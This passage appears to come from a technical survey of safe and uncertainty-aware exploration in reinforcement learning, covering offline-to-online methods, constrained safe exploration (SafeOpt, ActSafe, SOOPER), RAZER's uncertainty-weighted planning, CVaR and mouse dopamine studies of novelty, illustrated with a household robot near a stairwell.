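Recordings rarely show the best possible behaviour, so designers often let an offline agent continue learning online. Real outcomes can then correct its guesses, and a penalty on everything unfamiliar would prevent it from finding anything better. The sign has to change again. Yang and colleagues write the two targets side by side:

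$$y_{\text{online}} = r + \lambda b(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$$y_{\text{offline}} = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') - \lambda b(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, and $\mathbb{E}_{a'}$ averages over the actions the policy might choose. The bonus also moves back to the reward, where it now has an effect because the agent actually takes unfamiliar actions. Nikulin and colleagues freeze the predictor once it has learned the recordings, but now it has to start learning again.

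In the worked example, the penalty puts the familiar action ahead by 4.8 to 4, while adding the bonus to the same values puts the unfamiliar one ahead by 12 to 5.2. A robot that switches from the penalty to the bonus too early will take the unfamiliar action even if it is really worth only 2, which is less than the familiar one. If the robot switches too late, it may never discover that the unfamiliar action is really worth 9.

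An early change can also damage what the agent already knows. *A Simple Unified Uncertainty-Guided Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) explains that bold exploration produces data unlike the recordings, and that value estimates are least reliable on such data. Training on those estimates can erase the benefit of the offline phase, while staying cautious slows further learning. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that performance can drop or even collapse when the agent moves from offline to online learning.

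One response is to delay the change. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) averages several pessimistically trained value networks. The agent's first online states resemble the recorded ones, so in those states the average still gives unseen actions low values. *ENOTO* (2023) instead moves towards optimism, using its offline ensemble to encourage exploration once the agent is online.

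Guo and colleagues use both signs together. When the agent acts, it considers several actions close to its usual choice and favours those with high value and high uncertainty. When it learns, it applies the cautious offline training rule to uncertain examples and the ordinary online rule to the rest. The two signs do not cancel because one affects which action the agent tries and the other affects how it updates its estimates. Averaged over tasks, the agent improved about 15% more after the handover than the best rival. But the cautious rule protects only the agent's estimates, so a small change to a familiar action could still cause a fall near a stairwell.

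The right balance also depends on what the agent finds online. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which cautious policies did best when the online task matched the recordings, while optimistic ones did best when the researchers had changed the physics and the rewards. The paper's method, HiP3, therefore prepares a pool of policies offline, ranging from cautious to optimistic. Online, a bandit picks one at every step based on the current state, and only that policy learns from the step.

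HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. The best rival in the main comparison averaged 71.9 and 59.4. That agent learned online from scratch, yet it outscored several methods that had first learned from recorded data. Part of HiP3's lead may come from its learned model of the environment, which many of the rivals lack. But a version of HiP3 with the same online training and only one policy did worse on all 12 changed tasks.

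HiP3 normally ranks its candidate policies by trying them out in the new environment. Ranking them from estimates instead lowered the average on four changed tasks from 82.1 to 78.4, a modest loss where a trial run could end in a fall on the stairs. Performance still dips early in online learning, and the bandit learns which policy to use only from the rewards it receives. It will therefore learn to be careful near the stairs only if the reward penalizes falls, and only after some falls have happened.

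## Exploring for information within a safety limit

To keep a robot from learning about stairs by falling, a designer can measure harm separately and rule out any plan that might exceed a fixed limit. The robot can still explore where it has the most to learn. Exploration and the safety check use the same estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The robot's objective is to maximise this estimate, while the safety check uses it to assume the worst outcome consistent with the data.

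### Reward and cost as separate totals

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides a reward, every step has a cost, such as 1 for each collision. The dynamics $f$ are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. For a policy $\pi$, let $J_r(\pi,f)$ be the expected total reward over an episode and $J_c(\pi,f)$ the expected total cost. If the true dynamics are $f^*$ and the cost limit is $d$, the problem is

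$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,f^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^*) \le d.$$

A robot that loses 2 points of reward per collision will accept a collision to gain more than 2 points, whereas a limit of zero collisions rules them out whatever the gain.

Many methods for this problem guarantee only that the final policy stays within the safety limit. Safe exploration requires every policy the agent tries along the way to stay within it too. The agent can't check this directly because it doesn't know $f^*$, so it relies on a safe set of policies that it can show to be within the limit given what it knows so far. The best policy may be outside this set at first, so part of the agent's exploration has to go toward enlarging the set.

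The limit applies to the average damage across runs. With $d = 1$, a policy can stay within the limit even if it causes no damage in 99 runs and 100 units in the next. An average limit therefore suits minor damage, such as scuffed walls, better than irreversible harm.

### Safe sets in Bayesian optimisation

The idea comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best input to an unknown function in few trials, without ever trying a bad one. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers a learner that picks from a finite list of decisions, such as electrode settings for stimulating an injured spinal cord. Each decision $x$ returns a noisy reading of its value $f(x)$, and the learner must never pick a decision whose value is below a threshold $h$. One decision does not change the situation for the next, so the problem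 is simpler than reinforcement learning.

Their algorithm, SafeOpt, uses a Gaussian process to give every decision an interval that should contain its true value. It also needs at least one safe decision to start from, and a constant $L$ that limits how fast the value can change between similar decisions. The interval has three uses:

- Its lower end $\ell(x)$ certifies safety. A new decision $x'$ joins the safe set if some safe $x$ satisfies $\ell(x) - L\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x') \ge h$.
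- Its upper end picks out safe decisions worth trying. These are the ones that might be the best, or that might certify new decisions if their values turned out as high as the data allow.
- Its width decides between these candidates. SafeOpt tries the one with the widest interval.

Suppose the threshold is 2, the lower end at some setting is 3, and the value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Then all settings within 1 unit of that setting are safe. If more trials raise the lower end to 3.5, the safe distance grows to 1.5 units, so the learner has found new safe settings without testing them.

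Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never makes an unsafe choice and comes close to the best decision it can reach by safe steps. It may never find the best decision overall, because no chain of safe steps leads to that decision if a wide band of harmful settings surrounds it.

They also tested a variant that always chose the most promising safe decision. On random functions it sometimes got stuck, because it ignored mediocre decisions at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones. In data from rats with spinal injuries, both safe algorithms explored a large part of the reachable settings, while an ordinary optimistic algorithm violated the safety threshold fairly quickly.

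*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to flight controllers, starting from parameters already known to be safe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) builds on SafeOpt and reports faster convergence. These methods work well for controllers with a few parameters, but keeping an explicit list of safe settings becomes impractical for a neural network with hundreds of thousands of them.

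### How ActSafe explores

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, bring the idea to reinforcement learning by modelling the dynamics instead of the value of each policy. One trial can then tell the agent about many policies, because they all face the same physics. The method has six steps:

1. The designer supplies at least one policy that keeps the expected cost within the limit, perhaps from a simulator or from demonstrations.
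2. The agent fits a well-calibrated model, which gives a prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ for each state and action. Any dynamics that stay within a set multiple of $\sigma_n$ from the prediction count as plausible. Call the set of them $\mathcal{Q}_n$.
3. For each policy, the agent works out the highest expected cost under any plausible dynamics, and rules the policy out if this exceeds $d$.
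4. From the remaining policies, it chooses the one that would pass through the most uncertain states and actions.
5. It runs this policy for one episode and refits the model. As uncertainty shrinks, the worst plausible costs tend to fall and more policies qualify.
6. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops seeking uncertainty and maximises the task reward, still under the worst-case limit.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula:

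$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}_n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi,f') \le d$$

Here $f$ is the plausible dynamics under which the agent would meet the most uncertainty, and $f'$ is the plausible dynamics under which it would do the most harm. The two can differ, so a robot can plan as if the floor will let it reach an unexplored corner and still check that the plan would be safe if the floor were slippery.

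The two uses do not cancel, because the uncertainty in the constraint only affects which policies the agent may choose from and never reduces the objective.

### A policy the limit first bars and then admits

Suppose the household robot has a cost limit of 1, and three models stand in for all plausible dynamics. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Costs the three models predict | Worst | Uncertainty on the way |
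|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Practise braking on the landing | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Drive past the stairwell to a far room | 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The robot would learn most from driving past the stairwell, but one model predicts a cost of 1.6, which is above the limit of 1, so the robot practises braking on the landing instead. What it learns about braking also applies near the stairs, and after some trials the models predict costs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for the drive. The worst prediction is now below the limit, so the robot may drive past the stairwell.

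The first three predictions averaged 0.97, so a planner that relied on the average would have sent the robot past the stairs straight away.

The safer trials raised the lowest prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, so they did not simply make the predictions more optimistic. If the landing had been slippery, all three predictions might have settled near 1.3, and the policy would have remained off limits however well the robot could predict its outcome.

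The same rule also works for the hot stove, which an alarm based on surprise alone could not detect. If every model predicts a cost of 5 for touching the stove, the worst case is 5, however familiar the stove becomes. But As and colleagues assume that the cost function is known, so someone has to tell the robot that burns and falls count as harm. The robot only has to learn which actions lead to them. It also stays out of a harmless new room as long as any plausible model predicts too much harm there.

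### What the theorem guarantees

Under ActSafe's theorem, the true expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a failure rate the designer chooses. After enough exploration, the agent's policy also comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in the reachable safe set. That set contains the policies the agent could certify in a given number of expansion rounds if it knew the dynamics to a precision of $\epsilon$.

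The proof needs these assumptions:

- The agent starts with at least one policy that really does respect the limit.
- The dynamics and the cost change gradually. A small change in the state or action can change the result only by a proportionate amount, and policies contain no sudden jumps.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, and are independent from one step to the next.
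- The dynamics belong to a class of smooth functions that suits the Gaussian process, and their complexity is bounded. This is what makes the model well calibrated.
- The reward and cost functions are known and bounded, and the agent returns to a starting state after each episode.

A staircase strains the second assumption, because at the top step a centimetre can separate a stop from a fall.

The number of episodes the theorem requires can be enormous. It grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by at least 4. The theorem shows that exploration will end but gives no reason to expect it to end soon.

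The theorem also covers an idealised algorithm, which expands its safe set by adding policies similar to those already in it, much as SafeOpt does. According to As and colleagues, this version is difficult to implement when states and actions are continuous. Their experiments use approximations.

### Experiments with ActSafe

The tests closest to the theory used Gaussian-process models on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to swing up a pendulum without letting it turn too fast. In the other, it had to swing up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far from the centre. The agents explored for ten episodes and then used what they had learned to plan for the task reward.

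ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring. A version that planned with the model's average prediction instead of a pessimistic one did incur them, as did OPAX, which seeks uncertainty with no safety limit. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than either of the others achieved.

The researchers then tested ActSafe in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, where the agent worked from camera images. The limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Here the model was an ensemble of neural networks, and the disagreement among them measured uncertainty. Networks with random starting weights can't predict danger, so every agent first took 200,000 warm-up steps without safety enforcement. This was only 4% of the training, but it equals 200 full episodes. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less than three rival methods, but earned slightly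 less reward than one of them, LAMBDA.

A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another test, the agent explored a "safe" version of a task for 300,000 steps before the researchers changed its motor and the damping of the floor. Without pessimism and an optimiser designed to stay within constraints, the agent did not always stay safe after the change.

In the visual tasks, ActSafe does not search for the worst plausible dynamics. It adds the uncertainty to the predicted cost, with a weight $\lambda$. Leaving out discounting, the constraint becomes

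$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big] \le d.$$

The uncertainty the agent is rewarded for collecting also counts toward its safety limit. If the limit is 1, the predicted cost is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the agent can collect at most 1.2 units of uncertainty. If the model predicts the same cost for a new room and a new stairwell and is equally uncertain about both, they count equally toward the limit, and the agent again can't tell them apart. A suitable $\lambda$ would make the left side of the constraint a true upper bound on the cost, but the researchers treated $\lambda$ as a setting to tune.

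A safety limit can even speed up exploration. In a version of the cart task where reward was rare, ActSafe learned enough from a million exploratory steps to succeed. OPAX failed with the same number and succeeded with 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to OPAX also spending time in unsafe states, where there was no reward to find.

### Exploring while doing the task

ActSafe ignores the task during its first stage. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that this wastes effort on behaviour unrelated to the task and allows arbitrarily poor performance during that stage. Their method, SOOPER, seeks reward and information together and keeps a cautious backup policy ready.

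At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the backup. If the total reaches the limit, the backup acts instead. Suppose the limit is 1 and the cost so far is 0.3. The robot may take an action with an estimate of 0.5, which brings the total to 0.8, but not one with an estimate of 0.8, which would bring it to 1.1.

The pessimistic estimate penalizes uncertainty, while the planning objective rewards it. The penalty and the bonus do not cancel, because the penalty only affects when the backup takes over. During planning, an imagined run ends when the backup would take over, and it earns only a pessimistic estimate of the backup's future reward. This gives the agent a reason to find safe routes that don't require the backup.

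Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's average shortfall from the best safe policy, including during learning, shrinks towards zero over the episodes. In five simulated tasks where the physics differed from what the backup had trained on, SOOPER always stayed within the safety limits. They also tested it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it always stayed within the limit and ended with about twice the backup's reward. These results all depend on a backup that is safe under all the dynamics the designer considers possible at the start.

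### Making exploration a constraint too

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule very close to the three-model example. It draws several possible dynamics at random and requires a policy to stay below a slightly tightened cost limit in every one.

They also drop the exploration bonus. Instead, the agent maximises predicted reward while following a policy that must collect at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the agent doesn't need to deviate from it to explore. Exploration ends when no safe policy can collect that much uncertainty.

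On the pendulum task, this method found a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first. It stayed within the safety limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. On a real race car, with a model first trained on recorded drives, the method improved on its starting policy and stayed safe in three repetitions. The version that relied on an average estimate did worse on the safety measure.

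The safety proof requires at least one of the sampled dynamics to be close to the true dynamics. If each sample has a 1 in 400 chance of being close enough, about 1,200 samples are needed for a 95% chance of including one that is. Three samples would include one less than 1% of the time. In the paper's bound, doubling the number of state variables squares the chance per sample, to 1 in 160,000, which raises the requirement to about 480,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not guarantee safety with so few.

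### Learning without resets

SOOPER and the sampling method both return the agent to a starting state after each episode and limit unsafe behavior only on average. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) instead present an agent that learns in one continuous run and, with high probability, obeys its safety constraints at every step. To guarantee this, they assume that random disturbances never exceed a known size.

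Every plan must avoid obstacles and end in a known safe region under all plausible dynamics, and it must take the agent to an informative state under at least one of them. If the real system matches that optimistic prediction, the agent reaches the state and learns there. If not, the agent learns something about the dynamics from the difference between the prediction and the outcome. The agent always has a way back to the safe region, but it can replan before taking that route.

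The researchers demonstrated the method on car racing and on a drone flying among obstacles. Like SafeOpt, the method cannot discover safe behaviour that it can reach only by way of unsafe behaviour. For example, if a robot could cross the landing safely very slowly or very fast, but not at any speed in between, it might never find the fast way.

### Uncertainty used only for caution

SHAPO, a method by Mani and colleagues, considers uncertainty about the policy itself, so the agent needs no model of the world. Each update first finds the small change in the policy's parameters that most reduces expected performance, counting cost against reward. It then computes an improvement at the changed parameters and applies it to the original ones. Under a bell-curve approximation, this amounts to improving a pessimistic estimate of performance instead of the average.

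The paper's formula for a simple policy shows how much extra weight a rare unsafe action gets. Suppose the policy's actions follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and it tries an action of size 3. If the result is 10 points better or worse than average, an ordinary update has size 30. With the perturbation size from the paper's illustration, SHAPO's update is about 39 if the result is worse and 23 if it is better.

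ActSafe becomes less cautious as its uncertainty shrinks, whereas SHAPO with a fixed perturbation size becomes more cautious. At the size used above, SHAPO's perturbation corresponds to planning for the 16th percentile of performance after 100 independent samples and about the 2nd percentile after 400. Mani and colleagues also tried a perturbation that shrinks as data accumulates, and both the fixed and shrinking versions did better than the original algorithm.

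When added to several existing safe-learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, with five runs each, SHAPO lowered costs, raised rewards or did both. It also reduced costs in the highest-cost episodes, which matters because average cost can stay within a limit even when some episodes have high costs.

SHAPO does not need a safe starting policy, but it cannot guarantee that costs will stay under a limit during training. It also gives the agent no reason to find out what lies beyond the stairwell, so the household robot would explore only as much as the underlying algorithm made it. The robot would still have to make some mistakes before SHAPO could give them extra weight.

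## Weighing ignorance, chance and harm in a single plan

A separate cost limit, like the one in ActSafe, rules out some plans before the agent compares the rest. A simpler design gives every plan one total score, with separate terms for what the agent does not know, what is random and what would do harm. PRIME has terms for ignorance and randomness, but none for harm.

### How RAZER scores a plan

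Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, present a planner with all three terms, called RAZER. It tries out sequences of actions in a learned model of the world:

1. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, five in one experiment. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the average next state and how far the outcome will scatter around it.
2. The planner draws many random sequences of actions, for example 128 sequences of 30 steps.
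3. It imagines each sequence many times. At every step of an imagined run, it picks one network and draws the next state at random from that network's prediction.
4. It also follows the networks' average predictions without adding any noise, to see how far the networks disagree.
5. It gives each sequence a total cost, draws new sequences similar to the cheapest ones, and repeats this a few times.
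6. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

The total cost of a sequence $u$ is

$$C(u) = c(u) + w_A\sum_t\sqrt{V^A_t} - w_E\sum_t\sqrt{V^E_t} + w_S\sum_t\big[P(x_t\in\mathcal{C})>\delta\big]$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of the task itself, and the designer sets the three weights $w$. $V^A_t$ is the scatter the networks predict at step $t$, averaged over the imagined runs, and measures aleatoric uncertainty. $V^E_t$ is the variance between the networks' predictions and measures epistemic uncertainty. The minus sign on $V^E_t$ makes it a bonus, because the planner minimizes the total cost.

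In the safety term, $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of forbidden states, such as positions beyond the top stair. The bracket is 1 if the probability of being in a forbidden state exceeds the tolerance $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. The planner estimates this probability by fitting a bell curve to the imagined runs. The spread of the runs reflects both chance and disagreement between the networks.

Suppose the household robot is predicted to stop 30 cm from an unfamiliar stairwell. If only chance varies its stopping point, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, it has about a 0.13% risk of going over the edge. If the networks' predictions also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the combined standard deviation is about 22 cm and the risk is 9%. If the tolerated risk is 8%, the plan gets a safety penalty until practice brings the networks' predictions closer together.

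The same 20 cm of disagreement also gives the plan a bonus. In the middle of a new room, the plan would get the bonus without the penalty because no forbidden region is nearby. RAZER can therefore treat the room and the stairwell differently even when the disagreement is the same in both, provided the designer has marked the stairs as forbidden. It can also avoid a familiar hot stove if the designer has marked it as forbidden.

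### How the weights change the choice

Suppose the robot has three ways to reach a room. The numbers are invented, and the columns for chance and ignorance give the sums of square roots from the formula.

| Plan | Task cost | Chance | Ignorance | Steps above 8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known corridor | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar wet landing | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Past the new stairwell | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

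The wet landing carries the 1-in-15 risk of a fall from the earlier example, or about 7%, so it stays just within the tolerance. With a safety weight of 20, the total costs are:

| Weight on chance | Weight on ignorance | Corridor | Landing | Stairwell | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 28 | Landing |
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 30 | Corridor |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 24 | Corridor |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 6 | Stairwell |

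Penalising chance moves the robot from the landing to the corridor. A small bonus for ignorance has no effect, but a bonus weight above about 3.2 sends the robot past the stairwell, because the bonus then outweighs the safety penalty.

### Testing RAZER

Vlastelica and colleagues compared RAZER with PETS, an earlier planner that uses the same kind of ensemble but minimizes only the average predicted cost. In one task, a simulated cube had to cross lava by one of three bridges. The longest had walls, a shorter one had none, and the shortest was exposed to random gusts of wind. PETS found one route and stopped exploring. RAZER explored more of the map when given a larger bonus for ignorance.

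The researchers then gave both planners the same well-trained model. PETS sometimes risked the windy bridge and reached the goal in only 58% of runs. RAZER's penalty for chance raised the success rate to as much as 96%, but too large a penalty made the cube move very slowly.

In another task, a robot arm had to carry a box across a table, and random disturbances loosened its grip along part of the way. With the penalty for chance, the arm slid the box through that part before lifting it. A four-legged robot leaning forward over a fragile object almost always stayed out of the forbidden area but lost a little accuracy.

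In the tests with the arm and the four-legged robot, the planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of learned networks. These tests therefore show what the planner does with good estimates of chance, but not whether it can learn them. The researchers also measured the effect of the bonus in the lava task and that of the safety term in other tasks, so the results don't show how often a strong bonus would lead to violations.

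### Where a single score goes wrong

The score depends on telling ignorance from chance, and a mistake counts twice because ignorance gets a bonus and chance gets a penalty. Suppose both weights are 1 and the model mistakes 2 of the wet landing's 6 units of chance for ignorance. The landing loses 2 units of penalty and gains 2 units of bonus, so its score falls from 12 to 8. Lower scores are better, so the robot now prefers the landing to the corridor, which brings back the noisy-TV problem. The opposite mistake would keep the robot away from places where it has much to learn.

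Vlastelica and colleagues warn that a model with too little data can overestimate its uncertainty in some places and underestimate it in others. Radic Webster and Flach (2021) acknowledge in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* that their estimate of ignorance does not completely exclude chance. Their planner is also based on PETS, but it penalises ignorance instead of rewarding it, so confusing the two matters less. They argue that it can also be desirable to avoid randomness that makes safe control harder.

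They tested it on balancing a pole on a moving cart, after removing all training data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. The planner spent less time in the missing region than PETS did, but earned a lower reward. The missing region was unfamiliar but not especially dangerous, so the test measured how well the planner avoided the unknown rather than harm. How much reward it gave up depended on a weight the researchers set by hand.

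Another weakness of RAZER's safety term is that it gives every step above the tolerance the same penalty, so a step with a 9% risk of a fall counts as much as one with a certain fall. Raising the safety weight increases the penalty but doesn't rule out violations. In the example, even with a safety weight of 100, the robot would still go past the stairwell if the bonus weight were above 16.5.

An infinite safety weight would rule out such trades, but the planner could not rank plans if all of them contained a violation. Vlastelica and colleagues mention changing the ranking rule as an alternative. The planner could, for example, sort plans by their number of violations and use the other terms only to break ties. No bonus could then outweigh an extra violation, though the planner would still rely on its own estimate of the risk.

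### Adjusting curiosity as the agent learns

A fixed bonus weight may suit an agent that knows little and be too high or too low later. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, let the weight depend on how much the agent knows about each state and action:

$$r' = (1-P)\,r + P\,\mathcal{E},\qquad P = \mathcal{E}/\mathcal{E}_{\max}$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward, $\mathcal{E}$ is the epistemic uncertainty and $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is its largest value. At maximum uncertainty, the agent ignores the predicted reward and pursues only information. As it learns, it shifts towards the task.

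Ma and Lee reason that a predicted reward is unreliable when the agent knows little, so adding a bonus to it can mislead the agent. They prove that, in worlds with finitely many states and actions, the method's total loss of reward during learning is close to the smallest any algorithm can guarantee. But the formula has no separate term for harm. If a designer expresses harm as low reward, then at 80% of maximum uncertainty the difference between a harmful and a harmless outcome counts for a fifth of its normal value, and the robot would be least sensitive to a predicted fall at a stairwell it had never visited.

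Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, adjust the weight over time instead. Their method chooses the option with the highest value of $\beta_t I - H$, where $I$ is the expected information gain and $H$ is the expected shortfall from the goal. Leaving out small constants and limits, and assuming the agent can eventually remove all its uncertainty, the weight is

$$\beta_t = k\,\frac{U_t}{U_0}\;\text{quantile}\!\left(\frac{H}{I}\right)$$

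$U_t/U_0$ is the share of the original uncertainty that remains, $k$ is a constant, and the quantile gives a typical ratio of shortfall to information among the available options. If that ratio is 4 and $k$ is 1, the weight starts at 4 and drops to 0.4 when a tenth of the original uncertainty is left.

The best fixed weight differed across three simulated sensing tasks: 0.1 for locating a source of pollution, 0 for sending a response team when mistakes mattered more in some places than others, and 5 for deciding which suspected sources to repair. Across the settings Li and colleagues tried, 44% of the adaptive versions came within 5% of the best result, compared with 20% of the fixed ones. In the repair task, however, a high fixed weight did best.

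Taking a measurement did no harm in these tasks. Li and colleagues allow $H$ to include safety, but then doubling the expected harm of every option also doubles $H$ and the weight on information. The options keep the same order, so an agent that would accept a scratch to learn something would accept a serious accident for the same information, unless the weight reached its upper limit. A robot that uses such a schedule around stairs needs a separate safety limit.

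### Information as a safety benefit

*Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, which counts information gain as a safety benefit, does include such a limit. The paper's example is a robot with a loose wheel. When the robot drifts, it cannot tell whether it has misjudged its position or its wheels no longer work as expected, and uncertainty about one makes the other harder to resolve.

The proposed controller measures how closely these two uncertainties are connected. As the connection gets stronger, the controller puts more weight on gaining information and tightens the limit on risk. The robot stops heading for its goal and makes small test movements to find the faulty wheel. Once it has identified the fault, it heads for its goal again, cautiously at first. If no test movement fits within the tighter limit, the robot has to stop or switch to a safe way of moving.

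A risky test can make a robot safer overall if the robot uses what it learns often enough. Suppose a test movement carries a 2% risk of an accident, but what the robot learns reduces the risk of each later crossing of the landing from 3% to 1%. Over ten crossings, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.30 to 0.12, including the risk of the test itself. If the robot crosses only once, the expected number is 0.03 with or without the test, and if it never crosses again, the test only adds risk.

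The safety benefit of information therefore depends on which later decisions it improves. The objective in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* rewards knowledge of how the world behaves whether or not that knowledge prevents an accident. Li and colleagues come closer to measuring the benefit. In their sensing tasks, they add the information gain to the expected reduction in loss from the next decision. Including the information gain lowered the risk of a bad decision by up to 39% compared with using the expected reduction in loss alone. It helped most when the agent initially believed the source was in the wrong place.

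The evidence for the loose-wheel proposal is more limited. The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker. Hiding some of its sensors reduced performance by 19%, and changing how its body responded reduced it by 27%. Doing both reduced it by 77%, far more than the 46% expected from adding the two effects. But only about 13% of the 120 combinations tested showed a clear excess like this.

In a representative run, the warning signal rose before the walker fell. But part of the signal came from the share of hidden sensors and the length of the delay in the walker's actions, both of which the experimenters had set. A robot with an undiagnosed fault would have to estimate these values. The walker also made no test movements, so the experiments did not show that seeking information prevents accidents. The networks behind the signal were frozen, so they could not have learned from such movements.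 The paper suggests adding a second ensemble that keeps learning, which is much like running one predictor for curiosity and another for the alarm.

### Planning for the worst share of cases

RAZER penalises every kind of scatter, including unexpectedly good outcomes and randomness that does not matter. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at bad outcomes. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) defines it as the average outcome in the lowest share $\alpha$ of cases. For an outcome $R$ that varies continuously, this is

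$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le q_\alpha],$$

where a share $\alpha$ of outcomes falls below $q_\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

Suppose a careful route always earns the robot 5 points. A shortcut earns it 10 points nine times out of ten and loses it 20 points otherwise.

| Share of worst cases, $\alpha$ | Careful route | Shortcut |
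|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −20 |

The robot takes the shortcut if $\alpha$ is above 0.6 and the careful route if it is lower. Limiting the CVaR of damage would also fix the flaw in average limits described earlier, because the average over the worst 1% of runs leaves out the 99 harmless runs that would otherwise dilute one disastrous run.

Such an estimate needs many samples, because the worst 1% of 100 imagined runs is a single run. Vlastelica and colleagues prefer to measure uncertainty in what the agent observes rather than in its costs, partly because that measure, unlike CVaR, remains valid when the task changes.

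CVaR also becomes ambiguous when a plan involves several decisions, because the agent can apply its risk level $\alpha$ once at the start, to the final total, or again at every step. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the plan involves two coin tosses, each of which wins or loses one point. The worst half of the final totals averages −1. Applying CVaR at each toss means planning for a loss both times, which gives −2.

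Applying the rule at each step is more cautious here, but not always. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) examined the balloon analogue risk task, in which each extra pump can earn more or burst the balloon. Within a single trial, the agent that committed to a risk level at the start was more cautious.

### Mice and a new object

Animals face a similar conflict when they find something new, because it may be useful or dangerous. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) put an unfamiliar object into an arena that 26 mice already knew. In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached it cautiously, keeping its tail behind its body. Some later relaxed and exposed their tails to the object, while others never did.

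The researchers measured dopamine, a chemical messenger, in 15 mice. They recorded it in the tail of the striatum, which lies towards the back of a structure deep in the brain. Dopamine rose there around the time a mouse began to retreat from the object. Mice with stronger average dopamine responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails.

To test whether this dopamine affects behaviour, Akiti and colleagues destroyed the neurons that deliver it in 17 mice and gave another 17 a sham treatment. The mice without these neurons spent more time near the object and approached it more often with their tails exposed, though they still began with cautious approaches. This is evidence that the dopamine signal restrains engagement with a new object, which the recordings alone could not show.

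The brain may partly separate the attraction of novelty from its threat. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) found strong dopamine responses to new cues in the tail of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, a region linked to reward, dopamine responded only after the cue had been paired with a reward. But the tail also responded to rewarding and neutral stimuli. Akiti and colleagues think it probably signals a stimulus's intensity, which the animal uses as a first guess at the threat.

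Other findings make a neat division less likely. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024) proposes that brief dopamine responses to novelty help represent uncertainty and guide exploration. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* reports that novelty increased dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, while mice were learning about electric shocks.

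Akiti and colleagues explain their mice's behavior with a model in which the object starts with a default level of threat. As the mouse learns, it begins to expect this threat before reaching the object, so its caution at first grows. Because nothing bad happens, the expected threat eventually fades. But if the expected threat crosses a threshold first, the mouse stays away and never finds out that the object is harmless.

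### Risk aversion or pessimism

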